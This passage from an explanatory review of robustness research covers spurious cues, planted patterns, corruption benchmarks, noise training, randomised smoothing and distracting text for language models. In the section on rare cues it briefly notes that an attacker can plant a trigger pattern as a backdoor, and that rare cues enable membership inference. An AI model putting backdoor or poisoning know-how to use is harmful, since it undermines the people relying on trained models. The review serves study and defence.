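where xᵢ is the list of features, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and w is the list of weights. This rule favours features with large values. Suppose the core feature is about +1 or −1 and the cue about +5 or −5. Reaching a score of 1 with the core feature alone takes a weight of 1, which adds 1 to ‖w‖². With the cue alone it takes a weight of 0.2, which adds only 0.04. The classifier can fit the few examples that contradict the cue by using random features that happen to distinguish them, which is a form of memorisation.

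Holstege and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 examples, a cue that agreed with the class 90% of the time, and a varying number of random features. Models trained in the ordinary way did badly on new data in which the cue was uninformative. The researchers then tried whitening the data, which removes the correlations between features and rescales them so that the data vary equally in all directions. This brought accuracy close to perfect even for the worst group when there were fewer random features than examples, and it still helped considerably when there were more. Whitening requires no knowledge of the cue, but it removes only the advantage a feature gets from its scale, so it may do little against a cue that the model relies on for some other reason.

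### Group-robust training and last-layer retraining

Most remedies do require knowledge of the cue. Group-robust training, usually in a version called Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise, over the network's parameters, the largest of the group losses.

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. This fails if the network memorises the rare images, because their loss then drops to zero and the extra weight has no effect. Group DRO therefore needs early stopping and a strong penalty on large parameters. Because small groups tend to generalise worse, it can also add C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where the tester chooses C. The addition for a group of 8 images is seven times that for a group of 392.

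Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting, assumes that the network has already learned the core feature and merely gives the cue too much weight. The tester collects a small set with equally many images from each group, preferably images the network has not trained on, and retrains only the final layer on it. This is quick, but the size of the smallest group limits the size of the set.

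Delzer and Bender compared these remedies with several methods that use explanations of the model's decisions. The most successful was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender had helped to develop. An image generator alters each picture until the model's prediction changes, and a teacher then checks whether the true class has changed too. If the watermark has become more opaque but the person still isn't smiling, the method adds the new picture to the training data with the original label. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the cue matched the class in 98% of the training images.

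| Class and cue | No remedy | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of square, background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smile, watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair, gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer, hospital | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |

The comparison puts last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender gave it only 32 images, all from the original training data, and the network usually classified them correctly already, leaving little to learn. On a natural dataset of ovarian follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training images, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method. The counterfactual method had an advantage because its teacher was a model trained on balanced data, but it still lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to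 36.2% in a version of the cancer data where only one group was rare.

Results on Spawrious also depended on the training method, the version of the dataset and the network. With ResNet-50, ordinary training averaged 70.2% accuracy over the six versions, Group DRO 72.6%, and CORAL, which makes the network's features statistically similar across the training sets, 77.5%. None of the six methods that Lynch and colleagues tested reached 70% on the hard many-to-many version. The method with the best average on a smaller network, ResNet-18, was almost the worst on ResNet-50.

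### Planted cues as a test of explanations

Group DRO and last-layer retraining require information about which images contain the cue. Explanation methods might supply it, and a planted cue is a good test of these methods because the tester knows what they should find. Delzer and Bender tested Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which makes a heatmap for each image showing which parts influenced the model's decision, then sorts the heatmaps into clusters. Images that the model classified using the cue should fall into a different cluster from the rest.

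SpRAy found the groups almost perfectly when the cue was background brightness. With the watermark, it put 30 images into one of the rare groups, but only 20% of them had the right watermark. With gender, it produced no usable groups. Even in the successful cases, the researchers had to pick out clusters by eye because automatic clustering almost never worked. They doubt that someone who did not already know about the cue could have done the same.

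Some of these failures may not be errors, because the model may also have used accidental cues in the data. In the tissue images, SpRAy grouped together a few pictures with a black bar across them, all from one class. In the blond-hair data, it tended to group faces by background colour. Before counting an explanation as wrong because it misses the planted cue, testers should therefore check how much the model relies on that cue by breaking its link to the class in the test set.

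### Cues in one to three images

In all these datasets the cue is common. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, asked how few examples a network needs to learn a cue. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion (small pictures of clothes), each with ten classes and 50,000 or 60,000 training images. They picked a target class, such as "airplane", and added a fixed pattern to a few of its training images, starting with one.

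The researchers tried seven patterns. Three were small and local, such as a yellow square in the top left corner. Three covered the whole image with random noise, at a quarter, half or all of the maximum brightness. They generated the noise once and reused it so that the network could learn to recognise it. The last pattern, used only for MNIST, resembled the digit 1. They added it to images of 0 to test whether a network would learn a cue that looks like the core feature of another class.

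To measure the effect, they compared the network's predictions for each test image with and without the pattern. Let f(x) be the probability that the network gives the target class for image x. The spurious score is the share of test images for which

f(x with pattern) − f(x) > ε,

where ε is one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 here. If the pattern raises the probability of "airplane" for a picture of a frog from 2% to 15%, the picture counts. If it raises it only to 9%, the picture doesn't count. Strong noise can shift predictions even in a network that never trained on it, so the score means little without the score of a network trained on unaltered data.

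For the brightest noise pattern, the score rose significantly between zero and three altered images in all three collections and for both target classes tested. In some cases a single image among 60,000 was enough. The noise patterns generally had higher scores than the small patterns, perhaps because they change many more pixels. Networks also learned the pattern that looked like a 1. On CIFAR-10, networks learned the pattern even though the training program shifted the images at random, which moved the pattern around.

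A rise of just over ten percentage points counts toward the score, so a network can score high without misclassifying the images. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. Adding the pattern to all the test images from other classes lowered accuracy even for networks trained on unaltered data, and accuracy fell further only after about 10 to 100 altered training images. One to three images can therefore be enough for a network to pick up the cue, but it takes more to noticeably reduce its accuracy.

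Yang and colleagues found a similar effect with natural cues. They used NICO++, a collection of photographs labeled by object and setting, such as autumn or water. They removed every training image with a particular setting, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, putting back ten such images significantly increased how often the network mistook other objects in that setting for that kind of object.

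A simple model makes it easier to explain why so few examples suffice. The researchers analysed linear regression with two classes, where a share γ of one class has the pattern. If the pattern is strong compared with the ordinary variation in the same features, its effect jumps as soon as γ rises above zero. The pattern never appears in the other class, so nothing in the training data contradicts it. A made-up number inserted into financial news is easy to memorise for the same reason.

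Rare cues can also reveal private information. Yang and colleagues mention a classifier that was trained on a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background and then gave the label "Tony Blair" a higher probability for any picture with a pink background. Someone with access to the model could use this to infer that the photograph was in the training data. In their own experiments, an attack to determine whether an image was in the training set was generally more accurate on altered images when few images had been altered.

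Two of the remedies tested worked reasonably well. Adding random noise to the training images and penalising large parameters both lowered the spurious score and made the network more accurate on images with the pattern, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. Limiting the size of each training step (gradient clipping) helped but reduced accuracy, and two methods for removing the influence of the altered examples after training were ineffective. None of these remedies completely prevented the network from learning the cue. Differentially private training could, as it did with canaries, but it might reduce accuracy considerably. Balancing the groups requires knowing that the cue exists. An attacker can exploit the same sensitivity by planting a pattern that triggers a backdoor.

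### Cues in fine-tuning data for language models

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, and these examples can also contain misleading cues. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods for this training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, teaches it to favour the better answer in each pair. KTO also teaches it to favour good answers over bad ones, but doesn't require them to come in pairs.

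The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, built nine training sets for three kinds of task: answering questions about a document, solving arithmetic word problems, and following instructions such as a word limit. In one set, only the good answers contained an irrelevant date. In another, the correct solutions always contained certain common words. Other sets restricted the answers, for example by keeping every arithmetic answer between 1 and 5. Each set came in two versions, with the bias in 10% or 90% of the examples. The experiments used three sizes of Llama model, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, and produced 162 trained models.

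No training method was best on every task. On most of the document questions, supervised fine-tuning was correct about 40 to 48% of the time and the preference methods 30 to 34%. On arithmetic, the preference methods did better at both the 10% and 90% rates. Raising the rate had surprisingly little effect on arithmetic accuracy, which sometimes even rose. Accuracy fell sharply in one of the document tasks, where the good answer in the biased examples was always "no answer". Most models did so badly on two of the three instruction tasks at both rates that those results provide little evidence about cues.

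Shuieh and colleagues suspect that the preference methods overemphasise whatever distinguishes good answers from bad ones, including an irrelevant date. That is plausible, because supervised fine-tuning never uses the bad answers and so can't learn from the contrast. But the experiment compares 10% bias with 90% and has no version without bias, so a method that was simply better at document questions would also have scored higher.

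The small effect on arithmetic may also be due to how the researchers built the bias. To get small answers, they added an extra step to the problem. In one question, the model must find how many baseball cards a girl keeps, which is 20, and then divide by 20. The model still has to solve the original problem, so training on such questions may not teach it to guess small numbers.

### Disagreement between benchmarks

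*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the benchmarks researchers use to decide which remedy is best, such as Waterbirds, often produce conflicting rankings. In published results for 22 training methods, last-layer retraining was the best on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. Overall, scores on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

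Bell and colleagues proposed three requirements for a valid benchmark. A model trained in the ordinary way should do much worse on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is nothing to fix. Different methods should get different scores. The benchmark's results should agree most with those of other benchmarks that measure the same thing.

To apply the last requirement, they needed a measure of how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the cue. The strength of the connection between cue and class is not enough. A network that receives Colored MNIST in black and white cannot use the colour, however closely it follows the class. They therefore trained two versions of a model, one in the ordinary way and one that gives more weight to examples from small groups, and compared them on the worst group:

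K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ordinary model) ].

A high K means that reweighting helps a lot, so the cue probably causes most of the difficulty. As expected, K rose when the researchers altered Waterbirds by strengthening the connection between bird type and background or by obscuring the birds, and it fell when they obscured the backgrounds.

| Benchmark | Task | K | Spread between groups |
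|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour | 2.39 | 23.6 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 1.35 | 31.5 |
| Waterbirds | Birds | 1.32 | 12.7 |
| ImageNetBG | Objects | −0.01 | 0.7 |
| MultiNLI | Pairs of sentences | −0.15 | 10.8 |
| NICO++ | Objects in settings | −0.47 | 11.1 |

The last column is the standard deviation, in percentage points, of an ordinary model's accuracy across groups. ImageNetBG failed all three requirements because it has no real worst group. MultiNLI failed the last one because its agreement with other benchmarks was unrelated to how similar their K values were. NICO++ has a low K but an average worst-group accuracy of 38%, so it is hard mainly for reasons K doesn't measure, which helps explain why it disagrees with Waterbirds.

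Waterbirds did very well on the agreement test, but the comparison included Citybirds, which Bell and colleagues had made by giving the Waterbirds images urban and rural backgrounds. The two benchmarks were bound to agree, which probably raised both their scores. The rankings of methods are also somewhat unstable even on one benchmark. In the researchers' own runs, a method called LISA did best on Waterbirds, rather than last-layer retraining.

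Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a method for a new dataset by calculating the dataset's K and using the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. In a trial on eight datasets, this gave the best or joint best result on five. It beat the method with the best average over all benchmarks by at most about two percentage points, and it did worse on two datasets. Group DRO and simple reweighting or resampling of the training data did well across most benchmarks, so they are reasonable choices when no benchmark is similar.

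### Test sets in which the cue still works

Benchmarks for domain generalisation, the ability to handle data from a new source, have a different problem. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared specialised training methods on seven datasets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as any of them. On many such benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on the new data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Some researchers concluded that misleading cues rarely matter in practice.

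Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the benchmarks are at fault. Suppose, for example, that digits are so blurred that their shape gives the right class only 65% of the time, while colour gives it 90% of the time in training. If colour is still right 70% of the time in the test set, a model that uses only colour beats one that uses only shape in both training and testing, so the benchmark favours models that rely on the cue. If colour is right only 10% of the time in the test set, the shape model does better there. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a change in the data does reveal reliance on a cue, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still showed accuracy on the line.

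Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, says that benchmarks containing the same misleading cues as the training data inflate confidence in a model's robustness. It gives the example of a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. That model would score well on a test set in which most patients with collapsed lungs already have tubes, but it could miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

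The benchmarks can still be useful despite this argument. If the new data will resemble a benchmark where the cue still works, ordinary training may well be the best choice. But a high score on that benchmark doesn't show how the model would do if the cue stopped working.

One benchmark can also contain both situations. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test data of widely used benchmarks and found groups of similar examples on which accuracy on the line does not hold. The overall score had hidden these failures, much as average accuracy hides poor performance on the worst group.

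### Natural cues in vision-language models

Planting a cue in the training data is impractical for a large model that has already trained on much of the web. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead looked for cues that such models had already picked up. They started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, and GPT-4o got 11,225 of them wrong. GPT-4o and then human reviewers narrowed these down to 194 errors that a misleading cue might explain. For example, an umbrella might make a model answer "rainy" even though the sun is shining.

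The researchers then tested each suspected cue by generating ten images with it and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a cue if at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse on the images that contained it. This left 124 cues.

None of the 15 models tested answered more than 35% of the original 124 questions correctly, although random guessing would give 40.7%. The models scored between 68% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The low scores are partly due to selection, because the researchers started with questions that GPT-4o had got wrong and kept those with a tempting wrong answer. GPT-4o scored only 17%. The 124 questions are 0.2% of the original collection, so the benchmark shows that such errors exist but not how common they are. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test for the other models, and the best score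 on these was 50%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Warning the models about misleading features helped to some extent, and raised GPT-4o's score on the original questions from 16% to 42% in one comparison. Fine-tuning on generated pictures with some of the cues helped more, even with cues that were not in the fine-tuning data:

| Model and fine-tuning data | Questions with unfamiliar cues | Ordinary questions |
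|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B, none | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, pictures with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, mixture | 71.2% | 64.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pictures with cues | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mixture | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The researchers conclude that the models learned to ignore shortcuts in general, including some they had needed to do well on ordinary questions. But the fine-tuning data may instead have replaced one misleading cue with another. In the pictures with cues, the answer that the most striking object suggests is usually wrong, so a model could learn to avoid the obvious answer. This would raise its score on unfamiliar cues and lower it on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

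## Corrupted images and irrelevant text added to inputs

A planted cue misleads a model because the training data connect it with a class. Fog in a photograph or a stray sentence in a question can lower accuracy even though it usually has no such connection. To measure this effect, testers alter only the trained model's inputs, as in the spam example with sentences about the weather. They have to assume that the alteration doesn't change the right answer. Light fog doesn't change which animal a photograph shows, but an extra sentence may change what an arithmetic problem means.

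### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which became the standard test for corrupted images. It applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs. Three types add random noise, four blur the image, four imitate weather or daylight, and four imitate digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images, so the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the test is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions that were not in its training data.

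Raw error rates are hard to compare across types, since fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. The benchmark therefore divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For corruption type c,

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

where E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 types, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

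A network can get a low mCE just by being more accurate on clean images. Suppose AlexNet gets 80% of foggy images wrong on average and a newer network gets 62% wrong. The newer network's corruption error is 62/80, or 77.5%. But if their error rates on clean images are 44% and 24%, fog adds 36 points to AlexNet's error rate and 38 to the newer network's. Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative score compares these increases and gives 38/36, or 106%, so by this measure the newer network is slightly less robust.

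ResNet-50 had the lowest mean corruption error (mCE) of the seven networks in the main comparison, at 76.7. Its scores on individual corruptions ranged from 57 for brightness to 89 for glass blur, which imitates the view through frosted glass. But by the relative measure, networks had made almost no progress since AlexNet.

Newer models have improved greatly on those scores. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C error of 19.6 for an image model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor and 22.7 for the best competitor. This figure may not be on the same scale as ResNet-50's 76.7, but the improvement is large either way. Even if 19.6 is a plain error rate, the model makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images than ResNet-50 made on clean ones, where its error rate was 23.9%.

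Part of this progress may come from the training data. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that modern image models learn from huge, largely unfiltered collections of web images, which contain plenty of blur, noise and fog. A good score on ImageNet-C might only mean that a model has trained on similar damage. Li and colleagues designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 image models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on these distortions.

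The new test was much harder and spread the models' scores more widely. Among nine models trained on the same web collection, the standard deviation was about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other common tests. Li and colleagues also had 19 people classify the distorted images in a darkened laboratory, with two and a half seconds to look at each. The best models matched or beat the best of these people. The task had only 16 broad classes, but the result suggests that familiarity with web images doesn't explain all of the progress.

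### Severity and difficulty

For models that answer questions about images, more visible damage often does not make an image harder to interpret, although the five severity levels imply that it does. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available models with 49 kinds of alteration, most at three strengths. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture, strong darkening lowered the scores of nine of the models by only 1.6 points on average. Mild glass blur, which a person would barely notice, lowered them by 8.1 points. The most harmful alterations stretched, warped or resampled the image, and the largest drop for any model was 34 points.

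Saxena and colleagues also adjust for how much a model needs the image. They remove the image, measure how much accuracy falls, and divide the loss from each alteration by that amount. Molmo2-8B answered 88.4% of the MMBench questions correctly with the image and 40.0% without it. The most damaging alteration lowered its accuracy by 33.9 points, or 70% of the accuracy gained from having the image. This is a more informative baseline than AlexNet for such models, because some questions are easy to guess from the wording.

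Two of the simplest alterations lowered scores surprisingly far. Turning the image upside down lowered them more than 39 of the 42 graded alterations did at full strength, and inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1 points. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models depend heavily on orientation and colour. But the questions and official answers stayed the same. If a question is about the colour of a car or which object is on top, the alteration changes the right answer, and a model that describes the altered image correctly is marked wrong.

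Very strong corruption can also make it unreasonable to expect the official answer. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image models, leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the damage often obscures the object. A model's error on an image that nobody could classify is weak evidence of how robust the model is.

### Training on noisy inputs

Developers can also add the corruption to the training data, so that the model learns to cope with it. For a linear model, a short calculation shows the effect. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the prediction w · x for an example x with target t. During training, the developers add random noise ε with mean zero and variance s² to every input, independently. The squared error becomes

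(w · (x + ε) − t)² = (w · x − t)² + 2(w · x − t)(w · ε) + (w · ε)².

The first term on the right is the ordinary squared error. The second averages to zero, because the noise is positive as much as it is negative. The third averages to s²w₁² + s²w₂² + …, because the noise in one input is unrelated to the noise in another. So

average error with noise = error without noise + s²‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the squared length of the weight vector. Adding noise therefore has the same effect as a penalty on large weights.

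Suppose two thermometers always show the same temperature. A model can put a weight of 1 on one of them or a weight of ½ on each, and its predictions on clean data will be identical. The penalty is s² in the first case and s²/2 in the second, so training with noise favours using both, which is sensible because their errors partly cancel out. However, the penalty does little to discourage relying on a misleading cue with large values, because such a cue needs only a small weight.

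Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the result to neural networks. In a network, the effect of an input on the output can differ from one example to the next, so the slope of the output y with respect to each input replaces the weight:

average error with noise ≈ error without noise + s² × average of Σ(∂y/∂xᵢ)².

The penalty discourages the network from changing its output sharply when an input changes a little. For a linear model, the slopes are the weights, so the penalty reduces to the earlier formula. That formula holds for noise of any size, but Bishop's holds only for small noise. His first version also contained a term that depended on the curvature of the network's output. He showed that this term vanishes, to the same level of approximation, for the function that minimises the error, provided the network is flexible enough to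 represent it. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) derives the same penalty for a network that fits its training data closely, and describes the result as a function that is flat around each training example.

### How much noisy training data is enough

Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center measured how many noisy training images a network needs to become robust. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and corrupted between 0 and 100% of the training images. They used Gaussian noise, blur, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. They applied each at three strengths and ran every setting ten times.

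Training on a small share of noisy images gave most of the benefit. With salt-and-pepper noise on a fifth of the pixels in every test image, a network trained on clean images was about 25% accurate. With noise in 10 to 20% of the training images, accuracy rose to about 91%. For the strongest blur, it rose from about 20% to above 80%. Accuracy leveled off for all three corruptions beyond 10% noisy images.

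Some corruptions in the training images reduced accuracy on clean images more than others. Salt-and-pepper noise lowered it only from about 92% to 91%, even at its strongest. Mild blur was also harmless, but stronger blur lowered clean accuracy by around 20% as the share of blurred training images grew. The network can probably fill in a few missing pixels from their neighbours. But blur removes fine detail from the whole image, so a network trained mostly on blurred images has little chance to learn that detail.

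The experiment used a single network and very small pictures. More importantly, the test images had the same type and strength of noise as the training images. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur did not protect a network against other kinds, so the 91% does not establish general robustness to corrupted images.

A more recent experiment found a similar limit when noise was added inside the network. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) measured how a corruption shifts a network's internal activity, then retrained the later layers with random noise of the same shape. On small pictures of clothes with strong motion blur, accuracy rose from 30% to 64%. Noise with the same overall strength but no particular shape gave 29%, so the shape mattered. Noise derived from one natural corruption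 usually helped little or not at all against another. Stronger noise also reduced accuracy on clean images.

### Randomised smoothing

All of these tests measure average performance on random damage, but an attacker would look for a tiny change that makes the classifier fail. Randomised smoothing uses random noise to protect against such changes, with a mathematical guarantee. The program makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer.

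Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection this gives. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer cannot change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

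Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a distance on the normal curve: Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a normal variable falls below 1.28 standard deviations 90% of the time. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, where black is 0 and white is 1. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, an attacker limited to a change of size 0.64 could change one pixel by 163, or a thousand pixels by about 5 each.

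The proof considers the classifier that would be easiest to fool among those that assign class A to 90% of the noisy copies. With two classes, this classifier divides all possible images by a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For 90% of the copies to fall on the correct side, the boundary must be 1.28σ, or 0.64, away from the image. An attack of size 0.5 towards the boundary reduces the share of copies in class A to 61%, and class A loses its majority only when the attack reaches 0.64. Every other classifier with the same probabilities is at least as hard to fool, so the guarantee holds for a network of any design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier.

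In practice nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops an alternative without random sampling, puts the usual false positive rate below 0.1% and describes even that as too high where security is critical. Sampling is also slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with up to 100,000 noisy copies each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

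Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a guarantee of at least a given radius. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Later methods remove most of the noise with an image generator before classifying each copy. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, give figures for this approach at two noise levels, and for their own method, which uses a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image:

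| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

More noise allows larger guarantees but makes the images harder to classify. The zero in the first row results from sampling only 10,000 copies. Even a unanimous vote then shows only that p_A is at least about 0.9993, which limits the radius to 1.6 at this noise level. Sun and colleagues avoided the zero by choosing the noise for each image, and they also fine-tuned their classifier, but on ImageNet a fixed level of 0.5 was still better up to a radius of 1.5. At radii from 0.5 to 1.5, their method beat an earlier one that also varied the noise, but it was one point behind at radius 0 and eight points behind at 2.0.

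The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, so it doesn't help if the original answer was wrong. It also covers only changes that are small by this measure. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes no difference to a person, but it alters so many pixel values that the total change is usually far larger than 0.64. The guarantee doesn't cover fog and motion blur for the same reason.

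### Distracting sentences in reading and arithmetic

Altering one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so text has no equivalent of a slight change in brightness. Testers therefore usually leave the original words alone and add new ones. Jia and Liang did this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), with questions about short Wikipedia passages. They replaced the names and other key words in a question, made up an answer, and combined the two into a statement, which they added to the end of the passage. For a question about when Marie Curie won the chemistry prize, the added sentence might be "Lena Brandt won the physics medal in 1934". It resembles the question but concerns someone else, so the original answer is still correct.

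For each question, they tried several such sentences and kept the one that lowered the score most. The average score of 16 published systems, measured by the overlap between their answers and the correct ones, fell from 75% to 36%. Those systems were much simpler than today's language models, and many apparently looked for the sentence that shared the most words with the question.

Later tests used arithmetic problems. GSM-IC, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds one irrelevant sentence to school maths problems from a collection called GSM8K. Templates let the testers vary whether the sentence stays on topic, reuses a name from the problem, or contains a plausibly sized number. According to *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025), this single sentence could substantially lower performance, even on problems that the models solved without it. Giving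 the model example problems with irrelevant details helped, as did taking the most common answer from several attempts.

GSM-NoOp, part of *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, adds details to math problems that look relevant but require no calculation. In its best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Such additions reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

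### Distractors that cannot change the answer

In these tests, someone has to judge whether an added sentence is irrelevant. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* by having a program generate the problems from a diagram. Each quantity is a point, with an arrow to every quantity that depends on it. Suppose Anna has 3 pens, Ben has one more than Anna, and Cara has twice as many as Ben. The program can then add that Dev has as many pens as Anna and Ben together. Cara's number doesn't depend on Dev's, so she still has 8 pens.

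The benchmark, GSM-DC, also measures step accuracy, which requires every line of the model's calculation to be correct. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Distractors reduced performance more on longer problems. Yang and colleagues fit a formula in which the error rate grows as a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent of 0.49 for Grok on five-step problems. The formula is at best a rough description, because it predicts that the error rate would nearly quadruple between one distractor and fifteen, while the step accuracies imply a rise from 57% to 81%.

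The low scores also overstate how often distractors misled the models. Step accuracy counts a solution as wrong if any line of working is wrong, even when the final answer is right, and accuracy on the final answer stayed relatively high. The problems use arithmetic modulo 5, in which 4 × 4 is 1, and both models already struggled with five-step problems containing a single distractor. The decline in scores as distractors were added is therefore better evidence of their effect than the scores themselves.

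As with images, training on disturbed inputs helped. Models that Yang and colleagues trained on problems with many distractors coped better with different numbers of distractors and with longer problems. Searching through several possible next steps and scoring them with a second model improved performance by up to 6.29% on problems unlike those in training.

GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 are no longer leading models, so their scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. *Spurious Prompts* used specially chosen texts to show that some weakness has persisted in smaller models. Neither result shows how often an ordinary irrelevant sentence misleads a leading model today.

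### Irrelevant documents in retrieval

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and give the results to a language model, which writes the answer. To test how well the model handles bad search results, researchers keep a passage that contains the answer and surround it with others that don't. The correct answer stays the same because the passage containing it is still there, so researchers can attribute wrong answers to the model. In ordinary use, a wrong answer may instead result from the search missing that passage.

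The kind of irrelevant passage matters. Yang and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which documents that resembled the question but did not help to answer it made language models less accurate. Cuconasu and colleagues, in *The Power of Noise* (2024), found the same for passages that the search program ranked highly. Completely random passages, on the other hand, sometimes improved accuracy, by up to 35%. So the number of irrelevant documents is a poor measure of difficulty, much as visible severity is for images. (Web pages written to deceive are a separate problem, because they offer a false answer to the question itself.)

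Researchers often call a passage irrelevant if it doesn't contain the words of the official answer, but it may still support another defensible answer. For example, if the question is who holds a record, the passage may name someone who broke it after the official answer was written. A model that gives the newer name is then marked wrong, although it read the documents correctly.

### When an added sentence makes the question ambiguous

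The more general objection is that people normally mention things for a reason, and school problems in particular rarely contain useless numbers. A reader who finds an odd detail may sensibly conclude that it is meant to affect the answer. Suppose a shop receives 60 eggs and five are cracked. The answer is 60 if the question is how many eggs the shop received, and probably 55 if it is how many the shop can sell. "How many eggs does the shop have?" could be read either way, so a model that answers 55 has not obviously reasoned badly.

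Giving people the same questions can test whether the added sentences make the passages ambiguous. When Jia and Liang added one of their sentences, chosen at random, human scores fell only from about 93% to 89%. The passages were evidently still clear to most readers, so ambiguity cannot explain most of the much larger drops in the systems' scores. Comparisons with people are most useful for sentences like those in GSM-NoOp, which are meant to look relevant.

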